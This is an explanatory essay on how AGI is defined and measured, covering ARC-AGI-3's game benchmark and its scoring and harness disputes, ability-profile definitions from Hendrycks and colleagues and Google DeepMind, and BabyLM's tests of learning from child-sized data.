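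ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. The average puzzle takes a person about five minutes, up from 30 seconds. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each puzzle. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and competitions, with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. Language models that answered without a reasoning phase scored 0%, and in May 2025 the best reasoning models scored about 3%. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95% for GPT-6 Astra in its own results table.

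### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet listed the pass-or-fail format as a weakness of his test. He suggested giving the test-taker repeated attempts with feedback, and basing the score on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released on March 25, 2026, takes a similar approach with 135 small computer games, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colors. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, though most games use only some of these. The player gets no explanation of the controls or the goal.

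The game cd82 appears in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The screen shows a bucket, with a target picture in the top left corner. One key turns the bucket and another dips it in paint. The bucket's direction determines where the color goes, so the player has to turn it the right way before dipping it, repeating this until the result matches the target. A person has to find all of this out by pressing keys and watching.

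Every game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers ran automated players that pressed keys at random. Except for the easy opening levels, they accepted a level only if random play solved it at most once in 10,000 tries. They also rejected pairs of games if one short program could solve both. The foundation published 25 games. It kept the other 110 private and made them harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

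### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many moves a player makes. For each level, the foundation divides the human baseline by the player's number of moves and squares the result:

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the baseline and a is the number of moves the AI made. Suppose the baseline for the third level of a game is 30 moves and a model needs 45. Then h / a is 0.67, and the model scores 0.44, or 44%, on that level. A model that took twice as many moves as the baseline would score 25%, and one that took ten times as many would score 1%. A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero.

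Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the third contributes 3/15 of the score, so the model's 44% is worth about 9 points out of 100. A model that finishes four of the five levels can't score above 10/15, or 67%, however fast it is.

The formula limits h / a to 1.15, so a model that finds a two-move shortcut by chance doesn't get an enormous score. The foundation says a level can score at most 115%, but its published equation applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%. The difference is small in practice because no game can score above 100%.

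Only moves count toward the score, so a model can reason for an hour before pressing a key without losing points. Chollet's formula is about information, and in these games new information comes from moves, so the number of moves is a reasonable stand-in for experience within a game. The score leaves out priors, which the designers tried to control by limiting the games to core knowledge.

### What "humans score 100%" means

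At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that people scored 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The foundation didn't quite find that an ordinary person can finish all the games, though many readers probably took the announcement that way.

It paid untrained members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. 486 people tried 414 candidate games, with ten people on each. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed that level, so people who gave up don't affect the baseline.

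OpenAI later used the foundation's published records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The private games are harder, so a model that scores 60% on them probably does better than an average person.

### What went wrong in 2026's early attempts

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model before launch, at 0.50% according to the foundation's revised paper. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize examined 160 of these two models' recorded games to find out why. Its staff wrote down the right strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

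Most often, the models identified what a key did but couldn't use that to make a plan. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and had detected the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two findings, and it scored 0%.

The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. Priors can therefore hurt as well as help, as when a driver used to manual gears tries to press the clutch in an automatic car.

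Even winning a level didn't always help a model with the next one. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough to finish despite the mistake, but the second required pushing and matching shapes, and the model kept clicking on targets until the run ended.

When it failed, GPT-5.5 was more likely than Opus to produce the right idea but not settle on it, whereas Opus tended to settle on a wrong one. This comparison is less certain than the rest because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so the foundation had to get it in a separate mode.

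The foundation took these failures as evidence that the models couldn't build a correct picture of a new game. But the software that ran the models may have caused some of the failures, because it left them with very poor memory.

### The two harnesses

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 squares, so the record could hold about 40 screens at most.

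A person in this position would forget her reasoning each time she pressed a key and have to work out the game again from her notes. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and the software summarized the record when it grew too long, instead of deleting the start. On the public games, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

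The foundation chose a plain harness because of tests it ran before launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that a good score could reflect the cleverness of whoever built the harness, and that a real AGI wouldn't need such help.

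That objection is strong against a harness made for particular games but weak against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no advice about games and which OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products. When GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026, the foundation tested it with two harnesses, and it now publishes both results. The standard harness still carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning and summarizes long conversations.

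ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across several reasoning settings, Astra's best scores on private games were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". On these games, keeping what it had already worked out helped Astra more than extra reasoning did.

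Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the private games, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison. On the standard harness, scores rose from 0.5% for Opus 4.6 to 7.8% for Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% for Astra. The harness can't explain this very large gain, which took about half a year.

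The standard figure is better for comparing models, but 99.9% is probably fairer for estimating how quickly Astra learns a game compared with a person, since the human testers also remembered their own thoughts between moves.

The models had another handicap, which was that they received the screen as a long grid of numbers. Where a human tester sees a bucket, a model has to find it in the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits scores on these games more than planning does. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 solved some games from the same numbers when given a suitable harness. But the format could still lower scores, so a weak score could reflect poor visual intelligence as well as slow learning.

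Astra's results were still the highest known in early December 2026, although newer models were out. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compared Claude Fable 5.2 with Astra on programming, business software and robot control, but gave no ARC-AGI-3 scores. Some researchers have kept working on the 25 public games. *Schema* (2026) presents an agent that writes programs to model each unknown game, and *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) measures how much the software around a model changes its score. The foundation never counts results on public games, and to show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

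### Practicing for a test of learning

In 2019 Chollet wrote that a good intelligence test should be one that nobody can practice for. The ARC puzzles did not meet this standard. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model's reasoning matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. ARC uses the same color code, but the prompt mentioned neither colors nor ARC. The model's training data had evidently included a lot of ARC material.

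A lab can easily produce this kind of practice by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not the labs intended it. Chollet's formula would include that practice in the denominator as priors, but the published score doesn't include it, so a model that had practiced a million similar puzzles would get the same credit for the same answers as one that had practiced none.

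ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from its public ones, which makes practice harder but not impossible. A lab could still build thousands of games with a 64-by-64 grid and no instructions, and a model trained on them would already have learned to press each key once, check what moves, and look for a target. ARC Prize can't inspect a lab's training data. It also depends on some of the labs for money, and has said that five of them sponsor ARC-AGI-3. It has appointed a panel of academics to audit its testing.

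People come to the tests with practice too, since most of the testers in San Francisco had presumably played some computer games. Chollet replies that relevant knowledge counts for everyone and should be as equal as possible. But nobody has measured how much relevant knowledge either Astra or the testers had.

Models did very badly on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 when the tests were new, and very well within about 18 months. Those scores would fit either labs training on similar material or models getting better in general at reasoning and keeping track of long tasks. A new format would help to tell these explanations apart, provided that the foundation ran it on models that had finished training before anyone outside had heard of it. Practice on similar games would be a poor explanation if Astra also did well on the new format, and a good one if its score fell back to 1%.

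### Whether computing power counts as experience

Astra's run with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, and its run with the standard harness cost about $475 a game. A human tester received about $13 for each game she tried, before bonuses. If intelligence means doing a lot with few resources, Astra's high costs seem to make its win weaker evidence of intelligence.

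Chollet defines experience as new information about the task. A system that thinks for longer gets no new information from the game, so the extra computing doesn't count as experience. He deliberately left computing out of his formula, though he noted that others could add it, along with time, energy and risk. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each model's cost against its score, so readers can judge the two separately.

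However, a system can use computation in place of experience. The games follow fixed rules, so a system that has worked out those rules can simulate a thousand moves and make only the best one. In a separate run, Astra could write and run code, while the human testers didn't even have a scratch pad. Astra built simulators and search programs for individual games, including a maze solver that it later extended to predict moving guards.

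Whether this should count depends on how much harm a mistake does. A robot learning to cook should do as much planning as possible before it touches the stove, and few people would mind a large electricity bill if it prevented a fire. In a puzzle on a screen, a wrong move does no harm and computing is the only real expense, so counting only moves makes the machine look more efficient than it is. The expense can also change without any change in how the model learns, since a model that costs $342 a game this year may cost $5 in a few years.

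AI systems tended either to fail completely or to play about as efficiently as people once they understood the rules. This also surprised the foundation, which had expected them to need many more moves than people even on games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so by the foundation's chosen measure it learned these games more efficiently than people do.

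### Whether the goalposts moved

The ARC Prize Foundation applies the learning-based definition of AGI to every skill a person can acquire. Astra has beaten the foundation's test of efficient learning, but the foundation still says Astra isn't proven to be AGI. Critics of AI skeptics have complained for decades that skeptics stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine learns it. It is fair to ask whether the foundation has done the same.

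The foundation's main reason is that the games cover a small part of what people can learn. They have fixed rules, clear endings and a handful of controls, and a game takes minutes, while learning a trade takes years and has no clear end. A system can also get a high score without remembering anything from one game to the next, so ARC-AGI-3 leaves out most of what makes continual learning difficult. It doesn't test motor skills or language either. Chollet also conceded in 2019 that nobody had shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else.

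The record mostly supports the foundation, which didn't invent the need for another test after models beat this one. In its spring 2026 paper, the foundation described the gap between AI and people as a moving target that would need new tests. In March, when the best models scored below 1%, it had already started on a fourth version and planned a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3, a game-based agentic benchmark* (2026). If AGI has to be able to learn any human skill, passing one test of learning isn't enough to show that a system is AGI, though failing one can show that it isn't.

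But the foundation did raise expectations. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported the foundation's claim that its test would give such a warning. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress toward AGI. The scores then improved very rapidly. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, credited Astra for how efficiently it learns, and Knoop wrote only that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

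The foundation's standard for success is also a problem. It would accept AGI when it can no longer find anything that is easy for people and hard for AI, which depends on how hard it looks and how inventive its designers are. No developer can therefore know in advance what would be enough. The next test may make this worse, because the foundation is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and self-improvement in AI systems, and very few people would find such tasks easy. If it adopts them, it will have given up the rule that tasks must be easy for people, which made the earlier tests persuasive. A system could then fail despite being able to learn everything an ordinary person can. A fourth version that tested ordinary learning, such as picking up a hobby over several weeks and still being good at it a month later, would be much harder to dismiss as an unfair change in the standard.

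## AGI as a full profile of human abilities: the ten-ability tests

ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of learning, so anyone who doubts that it can detect AGI can point to an ability its games leave out. The ability-profile definition addresses this objection by using a full list of mental abilities. The two main lists draw on the work of psychologists, who have argued for more than a century about how many mental abilities people have.

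### One intelligence or several

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as French and music. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every collection of mental tests. People with large vocabularies, for example, are also better on average at arithmetic and at imagining how an object looks from behind. To explain the pattern, Spearman proposed that a general factor, g, contributes to every kind of mental performance, alongside skills specific to each.

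Psychologists use a number called a loading to describe how strongly a test reflects g, usually from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If two tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. For example, if a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a mental rotation test has a loading of 0.6, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. A person's vocabulary would then be a useful but unreliable clue to how well she rotates objects in her mind. The factor g summarizes differences between people and needn't correspond to any single thing in the brain.

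In 1983 the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner proposed that people have several separate intelligences. His linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial and bodily intelligences roughly match the language, logical, visual and motor intelligence of the AGI debate. He also listed musical and social intelligences. As evidence, he pointed to brain injuries that destroy speech but spare musical skill, and to prodigies who excel at only one thing.

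Psychometricians, who specialize in measuring mental abilities, mostly reject Gardner's theory. People who do well on tests of language also tend to do well on tests of logic and spatial skill, which we wouldn't expect if these abilities were separate. Bodily and musical skill are less closely tied to the rest, but many psychometricians would call them talents rather than forms of intelligence. A brain injury can damage one ability and spare another, but that doesn't show they are unrelated, because healthy people who are good at one may still tend to be good at the other.

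The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists, includes both a general ability and separate ones. In 1993 John Carroll published a new analysis of more than 400 sets of test results and arranged the abilities in three layers. The general ability, g, is at the top. Broad abilities such as visual processing come below it, and each of these covers narrow ones such as finding a path through a maze. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme. The theory still has critics, and John Horn, one of the three psychologists, never accepted g.

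### The well-educated adult in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC theory to define AGI as an AI that is at least as good as a well-educated adult across the whole range of mental abilities. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC theory, and Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on ten broad abilities. Each ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

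| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
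| Long-term memory storage | Recall a user's grocery list | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the center of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability divides into narrower ones with their own points. Reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (discovering a hidden rule), two for deduction, and two for understanding what other people believe. In one question about beliefs, a shopper picks up a can of moldy chips, and the model has to decide whether she is likely to know about the mold. Planning and adaptation get one point each. A tester can check adaptation by having the model sort cards by an unstated rule, which it must infer from being told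 "right" or "wrong".

The definition describes tasks without fixing a set of questions, so a tester can use the best tests available and then judge by hand whether the model can really do the task. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a good score on an existing dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient. A tester can also replace a dataset once models have trained on it, which should help the definition outlast any particular benchmark. The drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that two careful people can give the same model different scores.

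The human standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% means mastering everything on the list, and many people with good degrees would lose points on the sample questions, which cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, some calculus and the main aims of the Congress of Vienna.

### Where GPT-5 lost its points

GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 out of 70 on the other seven abilities. It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person. Researchers call such uneven profiles "jagged".

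GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of long-term memory storage: linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of stories and events, and recalling things word for word. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) attributes this to the model's fixed weights. Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, thought ordinary engineering would probably close all the other gaps, but memory needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

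GPT-5 also scored none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. On a test of obscure facts without internet access, it invented answers to more than 30% of the questions. Anthropic's models did so much less often, so Khoja and Hiscott considered the problem solvable. The best models of 2025 were hardly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

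In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI has replaced both models, so the 57% score doesn't show how close today's models are to AGI. GPT-6 Astra would probably score higher on reasoning, at least, because a model that can work out unfamiliar games from scratch should be able to infer a card-sorting rule.

### Adding up the scores

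Adding the ten scores counts a point for one ability the same as a point for any other, so GPT-5's excellent mathematics makes up for its missing memory in its total of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this can make the total misleading. A system could score 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do.

A geometric mean is harsher on uneven profiles. To calculate it, someone multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

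geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

If any score is zero, the product is zero, so GPT-5 gets 0% by this rule. The United Nations switched to a geometric mean for its Human Development Index in 2010, so that a country's high income could no longer fully make up for poor schooling.

The geometric mean, however, isn't a good way to track progress, because it can depend heavily on one doubtful point. If GPT-5 had scored a single point for long-term memory storage, its total would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 49%. A more generous grader might have given it that point because of the notes that ChatGPT saves about its users.

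A third rule counts only the lowest score. It fits Khoja and Hiscott's remark that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, and it assumes that strengths never compensate for weaknesses. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get zero, so the rule shows none of the improvement between them.

How far strengths compensate for a weakness depends on the ability. A historian who loses her sight can keep working by having documents read aloud to her. Henry Molaison lost most of his ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. His case supports Hendrycks and colleagues on memory, but it doesn't show that every weakness on their list is as serious, and few people would be much worse off if they couldn't spot a wrong note in a tune.

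AI systems compensate for weak abilities too. Their developers may put a whole library of documents into a model's context because it has no long-term memory, or have it search the web because its recall is unreliable. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they hide weaknesses and break down over weeks of accumulated work. But people keep diaries and look things up, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. A better test is whether the workaround still works when the task gets longer.

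All three rules give 100% to a system that scores 10 on every ability. The choice of rule therefore affects claims such as "halfway to AGI" but not the definition itself, unless people accept a threshold below 100%. Khoja's forecast used a total above 95%, and he gave a 50% chance that a public model would reach it by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system with that total would have lost fewer than five points, so it would have to score more than five out of ten on every ability. A threshold of 90% would allow a system to lack one ability completely.

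### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published its own list of ten abilities in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues name eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these faculties.

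The DeepMind list includes learning as a separate ability, with six kinds that include learning from rewards, from watching others and from practice. Molaison's case shows why it helps to separate them. He got better at tracing a star in a mirror over several days, although each day he believed he had never tried it. The list also counts forgetting as part of memory, since an assistant that remembers a client's old addresses as well as the current one may send a parcel to the wrong place.

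Generation includes motor control as well as producing text and speech. Motor control covers how well a system carries out a movement, while deciding to make it falls under reasoning and planning. Speed isn't one of the ten abilities because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it too.

They criticize earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking solid comparisons with people. They propose giving a large sample of adults the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI systems. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, a tester then calculates the percentage of these people the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentages with no overall total, so testers don't have to decide how to add them up.

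A system that beats the median on all ten faculties would do something few people can. If the faculties were unrelated, a person would have a 1 in 2 chance of being in the top half for each, and only 1 person in 1,024 would be in the top half for all ten. Spearman found that human abilities are positively correlated, so the true share must be larger. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the share would be 1 in 11. Burnell and colleagues also describe a stronger result, the 99th percentile on every faculty, which almost nobody would reach.

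The paper profiles only three systems, all hypothetical. One has serious weaknesses, one scores above the human median in every ability, and one scores above the best people in the sample. To profile a real system, researchers would first need tests for abilities that existing benchmarks mostly don't cover.

### What the competition produced

Google DeepMind tried to get those tests through a public competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The competition covered the five faculties with the fewest good tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced prizes totaling $200,000, half for the two best entries in each category and half for four grand prizes.

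One winner in the executive-functions category was Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the blogger zxsimon, describes how he and a partner built it. In the farm games, a player can gather resources each day or spend several days building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

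In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model, found an ideal match on its third turn but spent about ten more turns rechecking inferior ones. By the time it settled on a plan, the game had reversed the rules, and the model didn't look for a new match.

These failures look convincingly like poor planning and inflexibility. But Turn Bench compares models with just five people, who all found the battle games quite trivial. That is enough to show that the games are easy, but not enough to place a model at the 40th or 70th percentile of adults.

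Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) announced that two of the company's researchers had won one of the four main awards with GAUGE, a test of metacognition. They gave eight models questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, and checked whether a model that reported being unsure would decline to answer. This is useful to test because a doctor who doubts a diagnosis but gives it anyway is no safer than one who has no doubts.

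The competition therefore produced new tests for at least two of the neglected faculties. It didn't provide the large human sample, which is probably the most expensive part of the plan.

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind launched another benchmark, Humanity's First Exam. Its 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*) test whether a model gets simple everyday questions right every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). An average score can hide occasional errors on such questions. A person who knows her own birthday doesn't get it wrong one time in twenty, but a model with that error rate on a question has only a 60% chance of answering it correctly ten times in a row.

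### When a human test measures something else

Intelligence tests work on people partly because human abilities are correlated. A psychologist can test a person's knowledge of 40 words and learn something about their reasoning, because people who pick up many words usually also reason well. A language model may be able to define every word in the dictionary because its training text contained them all, in which case its vocabulary is weak evidence of how it would handle a new problem.

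Even a direct test can measure something different in a language model than in a person. Repeating nine digits backward tests a person's working memory because she has to hold the digits in her head. A language model still has the digits in its input as it answers, so any mistakes it makes won't come from running out of working memory.

The best evidence that this happens comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people look at a grid of patterns and choose the piece that completes it. Psychologists have long regarded it as one of the purest tests of reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people when given the pictures, but that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given written descriptions of the same problems, and did better than most people. For these models, the picture version largely measured vision, and anyone who read the score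 as a measure of reasoning would have wrongly concluded that they reasoned poorly.

A model that processes images poorly can therefore lose points on several abilities. GPT-5 lost six points for visual processing, three more for visual working memory, and two for induction, which Khoja and Hiscott attribute mainly to poor visual perception. This one weakness may account for about a quarter of GPT-5's 43 missing points, although the table makes the ten abilities look independent.

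Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reply to part of this criticism. They try to test each narrow ability separately, whereas a short intelligence test uses a few abilities as signs of the rest. An examiner who tests both swimming and driving doesn't need the two skills to correlate. They also recommend rewording questions to catch models that have trained on similar ones. The reply works as long as the list of abilities is complete and each task requires the ability it is meant to test. The Raven's result shows how hard the second condition is to meet.

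It is also unclear what a high score predicts. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test scores to how well they do at work, and zxsimon observes that little such evidence exists for language models. He doubts that his own benchmark predicts how a model would perform on real tasks. Burnell and colleagues likewise accept that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to practical performance. They recommend testing a system on the actual work before relying on it.

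### Weights and omissions

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. The choice noticeably affects the total. Leaving out speed, as DeepMind does, raises GPT-5's total from 57% to 60%. Counting long-term memory storage twice instead lowers it to 52%. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted as one ability learned at school rather than three, the total would fall to 47%.

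No fact about the mind makes one of these figures correct. Equal weights are at least simple, and they stop a developer from picking weights that raise its own model's score. But they still depend on how the abilities are divided, because splitting one in two doubles its weight. CHC theory justifies its divisions by how people differ from one another, and models may differ in other ways.

The Hendrycks list leaves out motor skill in order to measure the mind rather than the quality of a system's sensors and moving parts. This is a fair reason not to fail a model for having no arms. It is less convincing to someone who considers controlling a body a mental achievement, as DeepMind's list does. The Hendrycks list also doesn't perfectly separate mental from physical skills, since it includes moving a mouse quickly and working out which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase.

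"A Definition of AGI" leaves out the specialist skills used across the economy because no single person has them all. No well-educated adult can fly an airliner, remove an appendix and audit a bank, so a system that could do all three would be well beyond human level. The paper also notes that a product can make money without being intelligent, as the iPhone has earned billions. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost every job, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

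A system with a score of 100% might therefore be unable to do many skilled jobs on its first day, just as a bright history graduate couldn't start work as an electrician tomorrow. The graduate could become an electrician after a few years of training, but the system may not be able to do the same, because full marks on memory and reasoning tests that last a few days may not show that it can keep learning for years.

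## Learning language and vision from as little data as a child

An ability profile shows what a system can do, but not how much data it needed to learn to do it. A five-year-old and a chatbot can both follow a bedtime story, but the chatbot learned from more words than a child could hear in a hundred thousand years. Under the learning-based definition of AGI, this difference counts heavily against the chatbot if the comparison is fair.

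### Why people need so few examples

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that people learn quickly because they build models of what causes what, while the neural networks of the time mostly picked up patterns. For example, a pattern learner might notice that umbrellas and wet streets go together, but someone with a causal model knows that rain causes both, so she doesn't expect the street to dry when she closes her umbrella.

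In their account, this model-building starts from the core knowledge of objects and goals that Chollet's puzzles also rely on. People also form new ideas by combining ones they already have. Someone who sees a unicycle for the first time already knows about wheels, pedals and saddles, and only has to learn how they fit together.

The standard collection of handwritten digits has 6,000 examples of each digit for a program to learn from. A person needs to see a letter of a foreign alphabet only once to recognize it in someone else's handwriting, copy it, break it into strokes and invent another letter in the same style.

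Their best-known example is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's game-learning system DQN trained on it for the equivalent of 924 hours, while a professional player practiced for about two. DQN still reached less than 10% of the professional's score. Later versions reached 96%, but they also learned slowly. After two hours of play, one was still below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for pressing buttons at random.

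Two of the paper's authors then tried the game themselves. After watching two minutes of expert play, both beat the professional's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes of practice. This was an informal test with two players who knew what they hoped to show, but the gap is too large for that to explain. The paper also points out that a person who knows Frostbite can immediately play for the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by just a little. DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal.

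A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, since the people had years of relevant experience and DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point. People never start from scratch, and a machine that learns like a person would also have to apply earlier knowledge to new tasks.

Game-learning systems now need far less practice. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero played 26 Atari games for about two hours each, and its median score was slightly above a human tester's. GPT-6 Astra has since needed fewer moves than people on nearly all levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize found that it did so by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up, and using them to plan. This is very close to the model-building that Lake and colleagues found missing in 2016 and thought future networks might learn to do. But whereas people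 had a head start over DQN, Astra has one over people, because it had an enormous amount of training before it played the games.

### Fifty million words and eleven trillion

By about age five, children have heard roughly 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do, according to research cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). That averages about 27,000 words a day, or three hours of steady talk.

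For a current model, Nvidia lists about 15 trillion tokens of training data for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. If all the tokens were text, the comparison would be:

15 trillion × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion / 50 million = 225,000

If all the tokens in this round of training were text, the model would have been trained on as many words as 225,000 five-year-olds have heard. The true figure is lower because an undisclosed share of the tokens came from images and video. If only a tenth were text, the figure would be 22,500 children. However, these figures don't include the long round of training the model had already been through.

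The ratio exaggerates how badly the model learns, because the model learns much more than a five-year-old does, including how to write software and explain contract law. A fairer test would give a model about as many words as a child gets and check whether it learns what the child learns.

### BabyLM: training on a child's ration of words

In BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. The two main categories allow at most 10 million and 100 million words, which is about one year and ten years of listening at 27,000 words a day. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth edition, which keeps both limits and adds a category for English, Dutch and Chinese.

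The limits are less strict than they seem because models can train on the same text repeatedly. Entrants could originally make as many passes as they liked, and since 2025 they have been allowed ten, so a model can process a billion words in all. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't limit computing power. The organizers defended repetition by arguing that people can revisit remembered conversations, but Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified treating this as equivalent to repeated training on a text.

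The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The keys to the shed are missing" and "The keys to the shed is missing". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes the 2026 evaluation, which also tests basic knowledge of the world and the ability to keep track of things as they change. It also checks whether the same words are hard for a model and for human readers, and whether a model learns words in a similar order to children.

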